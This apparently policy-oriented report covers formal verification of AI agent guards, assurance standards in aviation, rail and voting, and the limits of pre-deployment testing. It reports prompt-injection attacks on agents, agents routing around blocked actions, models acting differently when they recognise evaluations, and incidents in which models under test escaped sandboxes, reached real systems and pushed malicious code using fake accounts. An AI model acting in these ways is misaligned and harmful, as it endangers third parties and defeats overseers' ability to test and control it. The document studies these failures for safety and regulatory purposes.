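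*Soteria* (2026) checks an agent's whole plan before the agent begins. Its verifier establishes that every tool call meets the tool's conditions, that every path through the plan follows the policy and that the plan can't get stuck halfway. A check on individual calls can't guarantee the last of these, because it might approve the cancellation of a customer's order and then block the refund that should follow.

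### What LeanGuard blocked and what it cost

Sankar and colleagues provide the most detailed recent results. LeanGuard allows a call only if some rule permits it, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies and the evaluation produces no error. The researchers defined the policy language's meaning separately from the program that evaluates policies, then proved in Lean that the two always agree. Any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the written policy, provided that the facts it uses about the business are accurate.

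They tested it with five Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba on two benchmarks. The customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, has 278 tasks in which an agent helps simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company while following a written policy. The attack benchmark, DTap, measures whether attackers can get agents to do harm. In direct attacks, the harmful instruction comes from the user, and in indirect attacks it is hidden in material the agent reads. The table compares agents without a guard to agents that used LeanGuard and received an explanation of each refusal.

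| Result, all five models | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 |
| Customer service: tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Attack benchmark: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Attack benchmark: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Attack benchmark: ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The zero follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls that its policy allows. The amount of useful work the agents could still do is more informative. In customer service, overall task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which was not statistically significant. Completion of the shop tasks, which are most like the refund agent's work, fell further, from 73.9% to 66.0%, while the airline and telecom tasks improved slightly. When the researchers ran one model four times on the official test tasks,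 its shop score fell by 11.9 percentage points. One of the shop rules was stricter than the benchmark's own policy, which may explain some of the loss.

The attack results are also limited, because the agents had permission to read records but not to change anything. They therefore couldn't carry out most attacks or complete ordinary tasks such as booking a trip. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence that the check itself doesn't interfere with a read-only agent's work, but it doesn't show how many attacks would succeed against an agent with permission to issue refunds.

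LeanGuard allowed no changes to records in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for the customer's passport details under a pretext. The shop could limit its email tool to the customer's own address, just as it limits refunds, but a rule that the email must be true would be much harder to write.

Explaining a refusal helped the agents somewhat. When LeanGuard gave the broken rule and a hint instead of a bare refusal, the agents later completed 48 of the blocked actions properly, up from 34. The researchers also built a search that returns corrected calls, each with a proof that the policy allows it. When run on old refusals, the search corrected 88 of the 252 calls that had been refused because of a wrong argument. In 64 of these cases, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. The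 agents never received these corrections during the tests, so their effect on completed tasks is unknown.

The check needn't add much delay. LeanGuard's proofs are complete before the agent starts, so nobody has to construct one for each call. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules and checks them for defects in advance. It reports that decisions take microseconds, because no language model is involved in making them. LeanGuard's often-quoted figure of 2 milliseconds is the median time it takes to search for corrections, not the delay it adds to a call.

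### Earlier systems and the verifier tax

Progent, AgentSpec and CaMeL, which predate LeanGuard, also moved authorisation outside the model. Progent limits which tools and arguments an agent may use. AgentSpec lets developers write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as one that stops refunds above a limit. CaMeL restricts where data can go and separates the steps of a task from untrusted data, so an instruction in a delivery note should not be able to add a step.

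On the customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues compared LeanGuard with Progent and with ToolSafe, which checks each call and gives the agent feedback. Without a guard, 2.0% of the conversations included a forbidden call that took effect. The figure was 1.6% with ToolSafe, 2.6% with Progent and zero with LeanGuard. Neither ToolSafe's result nor Progent's differed significantly from having no guard. But the comparison favours LeanGuard because the researchers counted violations of LeanGuard's own rules, so it isn't evidence that Progent fails to enforce the policies people write for it.

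Agents may complete few tasks safely and correctly even when most of their unsafe actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by about 65%. But in a study of agents that carry out transactions, fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly in most settings, even with 94% of unsafe actions blocked. The agents found other unsafe routes to the same goal, a problem the review calls the "verifier tax".

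LeanGuard's much better completion rates show that the verifier tax is not always so high. But the two results measure different things, because LeanGuard's tests can count a task as complete even if the agent broke a rule that the researchers hadn't formalised. Dantas and colleagues also give little weight for now to most of the field's main claims, including the verifier tax, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow settings.

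The refund proof is less vulnerable to this problem because Rule A limits the total refunded. If the agent can't pay £50 in one refund, it might try two of £25, but both count towards the total. The check would allow the first, which brings the total to £295, and block the second. A limit on the final result is harder for an agent to get around than a rule about one kind of action, provided that every route to that result passes through the check.

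### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

For decades, cost was the main objection to formal assurance. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed their proof in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, one specialist verifies about 435 lines a year. A bank might pay for this much work on the program that guards its payments, but few other businesses would.

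Language models have quickly reduced the effort that mathematical proof requires. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* described it as surprisingly good at a kind of proof that even experts find slow and error-prone, though it still needed a person to manage the project. By October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem were working at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude took a few weeks to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

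The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already ran such tests on these libraries. Claude turned the tests into theorems about every input up to a certain size, and a proof checker called Rocq verified the results. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs came to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit, in the widely used library libexpat. These bugs are some of the best evidence for the argument about testing, because the tests and the proofs examined the same software for the same kind of fault.

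The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 verified libraries" might suggest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out their scope:

- They concern 239 test programs that use the libraries, and not every function in each library.
- They establish that each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The program could still return a wrong answer.
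- They apply to inputs smaller than 64 MB.
- They assume a single-threaded program for RISC-V processors, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves.

Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries first, so those proofs apply to the corrected code. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it could not prove, so 123 is the number of successes, not attempts.

None of these proofs limits what an agent may do. They could still matter for the refund check, which relies on ordinary software to read the model's tool call and look up the order. If that software has a memory error, an attacker might take control of the program and bypass Rule A. The shop would therefore want proofs about that software as well as a proof of its refund rules.

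Later projects have moved closer to the software that businesses use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are far more common than RISC-V ones. In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved properties of the unmodified code that protects messages in the Signal app. These properties go well beyond the absence of crashes and include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages.

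The effort of reviewing a specification has not fallen as far. A computer can check the Signal proof's 6.5 million or so lines, but people have to trust the specifications and descriptions of the processor it rests on, which run to about 26,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the difficult part is now deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. For agents, this work may be manageable. An AI tool drafted LeanGuard's rules for the shop, the airline and the telecom company, and the researchers reviewed and corrected all 583 lines by hand.

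## How the law could require formal assurance

If AI can now write in weeks proofs that once took years, a regulator could reasonably require a formal proof before an agent moves large sums or runs machinery. Safety regulators have faced a similar choice for decades with the software that controls aircraft, trains and chemical plants. The standards in these fields call for more rigorous evidence as the possible harm increases, but few require proof, even where a failure could kill people.

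### Security, aviation, industry and rail

Common Criteria (2022), the rulebook of an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, an evaluator tests the product and looks for publicly known weaknesses. At EAL6, the developer must also supply a formal model of selected security policies, and EAL7 adds a formal specification and a formal description of the high-level design. A certificate at the top two levels therefore requires formal methods, but developers and buyers choose which level to aim for. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) records that version 3.1 of the criteria raised the threshold for requiring formal methods by one level.

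EAL7 is meant for extremely high-risk uses, and in practice suits only products with "tightly focused security functionality". A program that checks payments fits that description much better than a language model. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Thales earned an EAL7 certificate in 2021 for software that runs applications on smart cards, after proving security properties of more than 7,000 lines of code.

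In aviation, developers may use formal methods but don't have to. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats the two documents as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with its rules, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). Each function gets a software level based on how severe its failure would be, and the developer must meet every objective for that level. Proofs can replace some tests. Airbus, for example, has used proofs instead of unit tests in programs for the A380 and A350. But *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the draft of DO-333, says that some testing is always necessary.

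IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, recommends formal methods. It assigns each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. A SIL 4 function in continuous use may fail dangerously no more than once in 100 million hours. Testing alone can't establish such a low rate, because showing it at 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years on one machine. Even so, the standard does not require formal methods at SIL 4. In *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020), Jones and Thomas report that major European companies have repeatedly blocked attempts to make them mandatory.

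A standard can highly recommend formal proof without requiring it, as the current railway standard does. *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design* (2021) notes that the old standard, EN 50128, highly recommended formal methods at SIL 3 and 4. Its successor, EN 50716 (CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, 2023), recommends formal proof for checking software components at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommends it at SIL 3 and 4. But it also lists approved combinations of techniques, and one of those for SIL 3 and 4 consists of static analysis (examining code without running it), testing and a measure of how much code the tests reached. The assessor must accept that combination if the developer applies it correctly, so a company can supply software for the most critical railway functions without formally proving anything about its components.

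### Two rules that did require proof

The UK Ministry of Defence went further with Defence Standard 00-55, whose 1989 draft required suppliers to specify and verify safety-critical software formally. Several defence companies tried to have the draft withdrawn, but the ministry issued it as an interim standard in 1991 and kept the requirement in the full 1997 version. According to Jones and Thomas, a later issue instead recommended civil standards such as IEC 61508, which do not make formal methods compulsory.

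Swiss law requires mathematical proofs that an electronic voting protocol, the set of calculations and messages behind a vote, meets the state's security objectives. The Federal Chancellery explains that these should be proofs "as is usual in academic practice", so they need not be machine-checked. The rules also set out what the proofs may assume. For example, an attacker may control the voter's computer and most of the servers, and manipulation must still be detectable if only one of four control components works correctly.

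Under Article 10 of the Swiss *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* (2022), the Chancellery commissions independent entities to examine the protocol and the software. The source code and documentation must also be public, and members of the public can earn rewards for finding faults. A canton may rely on documents from an earlier vote only while they remain valid, and a change in the system's design, the state of academic knowledge or the law can invalidate them.

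| Field | Rule | Status of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| IT security | Common Criteria, EAL6 and EAL7 | Required for a certificate at those levels |
| Aircraft software | DO-178C with DO-333 | Accepted |
| Industrial safety | IEC 61508, SIL 4 | Recommended, not mandatory |
| Railways | EN 50716, SIL 3 and 4 | Highly recommended, but avoidable |
| UK defence, 1990s | Defence Standard 00-55 | Required for safety-critical software |
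| Swiss electronic voting | Federal ordinance | Mathematical proof required |

In both the defence and the voting cases, one public authority knew what it wanted the software to do and could refuse to use it. No single authority is in that position for AI agents. Legal requirements for agents should therefore probably start with narrow uses that already have a regulator, such as payments.

### What the duty would have to say

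A law that only told providers to "use formal methods" would achieve little. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on improving IEC 61508, describes a hypothetical company that gives the job to a summer intern. The intern proves that the design meets its requirements, but may have misunderstood them, and the company may later change the design. The company has arguably used formal methods, but its software could still be dangerous.

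The chapter proposes that a standard should instead demand specific results, each of which an assessor can inspect. For a program that checks an agent's payments, they would be:

- **Requirements:** an unambiguous statement of the limits, such as no payment to an unlisted account, with a check that the limits don't contradict one another.
- **Design:** a demonstration that the design meets those requirements.
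- **Source code:** a demonstration that the code follows the design.
- **Compiled code:** a demonstration that the program on the machine does what the source code specifies.
- **Run-time errors:** a demonstration that faults such as a number too large for its storage space can't cause a dangerous failure.

The law would also have to require evidence that the company is running the program its proof covers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital updated its software on seven of eight servers, so a proof about the new program would not have covered the eighth, which still ran the old code. That code helped set off about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes, and the firm lost at least $440 million.

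A provider might also choose too narrow a property. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that a proof about one program that uses a software library covers only that program's way of using it. It proposes proving properties of a program that can make any sequence of calls the library's rules permit, so that the result holds for every program that follows those rules. A payments rule would need similarly broad wording, because a proof that considers one payment at a time does not cover two that arrive together.

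### Six legal routes

A duty to supply proof could reach agents in several ways. The table sets out how each might work.

| Route | Who would write the specification | Who would check the proof | What would trigger a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator, under powers in the statute | Examiners whom the regulator appoints | A relevant change in the system, the science or the law |
| Harmonised or sector standard | A standards committee, with details from the provider | An assessor, or the provider where the law allows self-assessment | A change that affects the proof or its assumptions |
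| Licence | The applicant, with the regulator's approval | The regulator, or an assessor it accepts | Renewal, or a change to the licensed system |
| Public procurement | The public buyer | The buyer's engineers or an outside laboratory | Delivery of a changed version |
| Legal presumption | A regulator, by publishing the properties that qualify | An approved examiner, and a court if somebody disputes the result | A change that the provider wants the presumption to cover |
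| Insurance | The insurer, in the policy | The insurer's engineers or an outside laboratory | Renewal, a claim or a change that the customer must report |

A statute can bind every provider, but a mistake in it is slow to correct. The statute would work better if it created the duty to provide formal assurance and a regulator kept the list of required properties up to date. A harmonised standard under the AI Act would be easier to revise, and a provider that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity. But the standard would apply only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover most agents that pay invoices. A financial supervisor could cover those agents through a standard for its own sector.

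Licensing lets a regulator assess one system at a time. Utah already makes Nolla Health's safety protocol a condition of its prescribing pilot, and a financial regulator could make a proof of payment limits a condition of a licence. Later changes could be handled as they are in aviation, where FAA guidance has developers who modify approved software analyse what the change affects and then repeat the necessary verification. Under a similar rule, a payments provider might replace the language model without a new proof, but would need one to change the supplier list's software.

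A large public buyer could start requiring formal assurance through procurement immediately, without a new law. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) reports that big buyers, especially in the public sector, already ask for an "AI safety attestation" in their tenders. An attestation can be a signed statement without a mathematical proof, so a buyer that wanted proof would have to ask for it explicitly.

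A legal presumption would give providers a reason to prove properties of their agents without requiring them to. If a provider had proved a property of its payments agent and the agent then caused a loss, a court would presume that the provider had met its duty with respect to that property. The claimant could rebut the presumption by showing that one of the proof's assumptions was false. The presumption would have to be limited to the proved property. Otherwise, a shop that had proved that its agent obeys a refund limit might use the proof as a defence after the agent leaked customers' addresses.

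Such a reward could matter, because companies have a reason not to volunteer proofs. Thomas and Jones describe a meeting that Thomas attended before NATS, the UK's air traffic control company, commissioned a new system. Somebody there objected that giving the regulator formal proofs might lead it to demand them every time. NATS went ahead with the system anyway.

Insurance premiums could have a similar effect. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* argues that a platform offering skills, which are add-ons an agent can load, can't honestly tell its insurer that it has done more than spot checks unless each skill comes with a proof of what the skill can't do. The researchers are arguing for their own method, and their argument doesn't show that insurers ask for such proofs.

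### An illustrative three-tier rule

The following rule is an illustration, not a regulator's proposal. It bases the tier on the harm that could result if the program checking the agent failed, much as aviation assigns software levels.

| | Refund agent | Payments agent | Agent controlling industrial equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Limited loss of the shop's money | Loss that could ruin a company | Injury or death |
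| Tests and records | Tests with forged delivery notes, and an independent record | The same kind of tests, plus simultaneous payments and an attempt to bypass the check | Tests on the real equipment, including failed sensors |
| Proof | None | The check never allows a payment to an unlisted account, one above £5,000 or a daily total above £20,000 | A separate controller keeps the equipment within safe limits, whatever the agent requests |
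| How far the proof extends | Not applicable | From the requirements to the source code | From the requirements to the compiled code, including run-time errors |
| Who examines it | The provider | An outside assessor | Examiners whom the regulator appoints |
| New proof | Not applicable | After a change to the limits, the check or the route to the bank | After those changes or any relevant change to the equipment |

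The tier depends on how an agent is used rather than its type. A payments agent with access to an account that never holds more than £500 could go in the same tier as the refund agent, while a refund agent with access to a large retailer's main account might need proof. The regulator would have to set the amount of money that separates the tiers.

In the industrial case, the proof has to describe physical equipment as well as software. Suppose an agent controls the inlet valve of a 1,000-litre tank of chemicals. Liquid enters at up to 20 litres a second, the controller reads the level every 2 seconds, and the valve takes 3 seconds to close. The controller lets the valve open or stay open only if the latest reading is 900 litres or less.

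1. After a reading of at most 900 litres, no more than 40 litres can enter before the next reading, so the level is then at most 940.
2. If the new reading is above 900, the controller closes the valve. At most 60 litres enter during those 3 seconds, so the level never exceeds 1,000.

The tank can't overflow, whatever the agent requests, as long as the sensor is accurate and the valve works. But if the plant installed a pump that delivers 30 litres a second, the level could reach 900 + 60 + 90 = 1,050 litres, even with the same software. The industrial tier therefore requires a new proof after a change to the equipment.

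The agent also stays outside the safety controller, which is consistent with the railway standard EN 50716. The standard lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" in software at all four safety integrity levels, so a developer who uses them must record the reasons.

### What researchers and regulators have proposed

The best-known research programme is guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024. It has three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The tank example has the same structure on a very small scale, and its model needs only a few measurements. Nobody knows how to write such a model for an agent that answers email on behalf of a whole company.

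Ferrando's suggestion is more modest. Regulators could require formal monitors that check the language model's behaviour during use, together with statistical measures of confidence, rather than a proof about the model itself. Certification bodies would then have to accept evidence from a running system alongside the tests and analyses that developers complete beforehand. For the payments agent, this might mean a proof about the check, plus a continuing record of how often the check blocks a payment the agent proposes. A sudden rise could lead the regulator to suspend the agent even though the blocked payments had done no harm. Ferrando presents the proposal as a research agenda and doesn't offer draft legal text.

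None of the regulators' guidance on agents described earlier requires formal assurance. In rail, a draft amendment to EN 50716 would clarify the provisions on AI but leave the technical requirements unchanged, according to *Railway Applications* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body EVS.

Current technology also limits what a law could sensibly require. Dantas and colleagues found no system that offers formally grounded guarantees about an agent's whole task. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. A rule that required proof of an agent's every plan would therefore effectively ban most uses. A rule about payment limits or tank levels would require much less, and people can write those specifications by hand.

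### Cost, expertise and small firms

Companies that resisted earlier mandates could cite the 20 person-years that seL4 took. That objection is weaker now because AI can write most of a proof and the illustrative rule requires proof of only a few properties of a small program. Formal methods sometimes saved money even before AI helped. *Software is infrastructure* cites a European rail project with projected benefits of about five times the costs, and surveys that put typical savings in aerospace at 30 to 50%. These figures deserve some caution because the rail benefits are only projected, Airbus has not published its own savings, and companies are more likely to write up projects that went well.

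Expertise is harder to replace. Jones and Thomas conclude that the greatest difficulty in early projects was that few people in the organisations adopting formal methods understood the underlying theory. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024), a technical specification on mathematical techniques, also says that a complete proof may be too complex for an assessor to check reliably. An automated proof checker solves that problem, but it can't verify that a pump really delivers no more than 20 litres a second. Regulators would therefore need more people who know the equipment or the payment system, and fewer logicians than they might fear.

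A small shop could not afford even a modest verification project for every agent, but a supplier could prove once that a payment check enforces any limits a customer might choose, then sell it to thousands of businesses. Each business would enter its own limits and list of approved accounts. EN 50716 already treats railway software in a similar way, with separate requirements for the general program and for the data that adapts it to a particular line. Each business's entries would still need checking, because a correct program will pay a fraudster whose account is on the list. Any mistake in the shared check's specification would also affect every customer, which is a good reason to spend more on examining that specification than any single shop could.

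## Whether an agent's behaviour can be established before it is used

A proof can show that an agent's payments will stay below a limit, but not what the agent will do within that limit. Certificates and conformity assessments rely on tests for this. The maker of the recruitment agent tests its rankings in advance and declares conformity based partly on the results. Supporters of runtime limits and continuous audit doubt that advance tests can establish how an agent will behave, so they prefer to restrict what it can access and examine what it does in use. Which view a regulator takes affects cost as well as safety, because it can approve an agent once if it trusts advance tests, but otherwise has to supervise the agent for as long as it runs.

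### What 300 clean tests establish

Suppose an office agent has ten tools and takes six steps to finish a task. It can use any tool at each step, so there are a million (10⁶) possible tool sequences. A computer that tested one sequence a second would finish in under 12 days. But each call also has arguments. If every tool could take just 100 different arguments, there would be 1,000 possible calls at each step and 10¹⁸ possible sequences, which would take the same computer more than 30 billion years to test.

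Certifiers can reply that they don't need to try every sequence, just as a pollster doesn't interview every voter. If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean set of tests would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit is the same whether the agent has a million possible sequences or a trillion. Tightening it takes many more tests:

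| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Wrong refunds this allows in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation holds only if the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose 5% of real conversations include a forged delivery note, the forgery works half the time, and none of the shop's 300 test conversations includes one. The real failure rate is then at least 2.5%, even though the agent passed every test.

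Attackers make the test sample even less representative, because they search for cases where the agent fails. NIST showed this in January 2025 with an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a now outdated model. The strongest existing attack in a public test suite hijacked the agent 11% of the time. After testers wrote new attacks for that model, the best one worked 81% of the time. A certificate based on the old attacks would have greatly understated the risk of hijacking, even though the agent hadn't changed.

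Models also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. When NIST made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Testers can repeat each test to allow for this, but running 30 conversations ten times each shows how consistently the agent handles those 30, and is not equivalent to running 300 different conversations.

Even a good sample goes out of date when somebody changes a tool. If the payment company's refund tool takes amounts in pence, the agent sends "3800" to refund the £38 kettle. If the company then changes the tool to take pounds, the model will still send "3800", just as it did in the tests, and the customer will receive £3,800 unless another control stops the payment. A quarterly test like AIUC-1's might not reveal the fault until weeks later.

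### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee agents are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

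A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic audits its models for cases where they do act on it. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high enough to suggest that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. But Anthropic published little or nothing on whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is, or by how much.

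Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that telling an agent it is being tested can change its behaviour in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single environment. If the result holds up, a tester who measured only the labelled runs would underestimate cheating in unlabelled work by a factor of nearly five.

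OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents on long tasks responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was supposed to measure improved its results substantially when the description was correct, and worsened them when it was wrong. If the shop tested its agent with a blocked refund, the agent might assume that the test measured persistence and look for a way round the block, although it would have stopped with a real customer.

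The effect of test recognition on an agent's score depends on the model, the task and what the model infers the tester wants, so an auditor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Somebody would have to measure the effect separately for each agent.

### Drift and "substantial modification"

An agent can also change after its assessment even if nobody releases a new version. It may retain information from earlier sessions, learn from feedback or combine its tools in ways that the provider never tried. This gradual change, called behavioural drift, can invalidate the original conformity assessment under EU law.

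The AI Act's test is whether there has been a "substantial modification". As Nannini and colleagues explain Article 3(23), a change after the sale counts if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. They distinguish three sources of change, which would affect the recruitment agent as follows:

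| Source of change | Example | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation that the provider anticipated | Choosing among documented tools, or using an employer's job description during one session | No, if the provider tested and documented it |
| Learning after release | Adjusting the model's internal parameters to match recruiters' decisions | Potentially, if the assessment did not cover it |
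| Emergent drift | Building up a memory over months that changes which applicants the agent favours | Potentially, but the provider may be unable to tell |

Whether the provider foresaw a change can matter more than the size of the change. If the provider tests a major adaptation in advance, the assessment remains valid, but an unforeseen change that affects compliance can invalidate it, even if the change is minor.

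The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on product law, has a similar test for software updates. An update creates a new product if it changes the product's functions or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate, if it also changes the hazard or increases the risk, and if somebody then supplies the modified product or puts it into service. Whoever made the change takes on a manufacturer's duties, including a fresh assessment.

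These conditions suit updates released as dated, numbered versions. The recruitment agent's memory grows a little with each session, so there is no single change to assess, and nobody supplies the product again. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules.

The view that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift can't lawfully go on sale rests on what its provider can demonstrate. A provider that can't tell whether the agent still behaves within the limits of the assessment can't demonstrate adequate oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging or monitoring. This reasoning is persuasive for such agents, since a provider could hardly defend a declaration of conformity for a system whose current behaviour it can't describe.

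Nannini and colleagues described this conclusion as the current legal position in April 2026, but the Act's high-risk duties had not started then and still haven't. The Act also requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, so a court might accept less than a full account of every change in behaviour.

Providers can also prevent much of the drift by fixing the list of tools, stopping the model from learning in use and limiting what it remembers. Spain's data-protection authority already wants agents' memory divided between users and purposes, with strict retention periods, and these privacy restrictions also limit drift. Nannini and colleagues would add automatic alerts when behaviour moves beyond a set threshold, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification. A single recruitment agent with these controls could plausibly comply. Their argument is stronger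 against systems of several interacting agents, because they found no adequate published methods for evaluating drift in them.

### When models under test reached real systems

Mythos 5's record result on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark evidently did not indicate whether the model would stay within the scope of a task. In July 2026, a month after that result, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took out-of-scope actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

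This was one of several incidents in which a test environment failed to keep a model away from real systems:

| Test | Internet access | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cybersecurity benchmark | Blocked, until the models exploited an unknown software flaw | The models entered Hugging Face's systems |
| Cybersecurity tests that a partner built for Anthropic | On by mistake, although the models were told it was off | Models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
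| AISI's exercise for Mythos 5 | Deliberately on | The model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs |

Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) calls the Hugging Face break-in the first documented case of an agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. But one of the incidents at Anthropic dated from January and had gone unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

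In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that OpenAI had disclosed two more escapes. The testers had switched off the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards in the Anthropic and AISI cases, as OpenAI had for its benchmark, so these incidents do not establish how often a released product would do the same. They do show that testers can be wrong about basic facts of their own set-up, including whether it is online. AISI now says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

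Containing an agent during testing weakens the evidence about how it will behave in use. An agent that books interviews or issues refunds needs to reach outside services, and a sealed test has to replace them with imitations. A safer test may therefore resemble real use less, and a model may recognise a poor imitation more easily.

The incidents also raised the question of whether misconduct counts against a model that believes it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test and found that the model's reasons for believing this were invalid. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies'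 models and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the prudent rule for auditors, because a model that wrongly believes it is being tested can do real damage.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the recreated test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Test results alone can't easily separate the two explanations.

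### How far scenarios and repeated tests can bound the risk

Supporters of certification can accept most of these problems and still argue that a well-chosen set of scenarios, repeated after each change, is far better than no test. Tuan and Sanyal develop this argument furthest in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), where they generate tests from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, rules and limits.

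1. The assessor defines the agent's "operational envelope": its permitted actions and subject areas, the safety and legal rules it must follow, and its level of autonomy.
2. Software writes at least two scenarios for each regulation. In one the agent should apply the rule correctly, and in the other it should detect and refuse a violation.
3. If a rule contains a number, the software adds cases just above and below it. For the £38 kettle, these could be refunds of £38.01 and £37.99.
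4. The software also writes attacks on each permitted action, such as prompt injections.
5. The agent receives a certificate for that exact version, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected.

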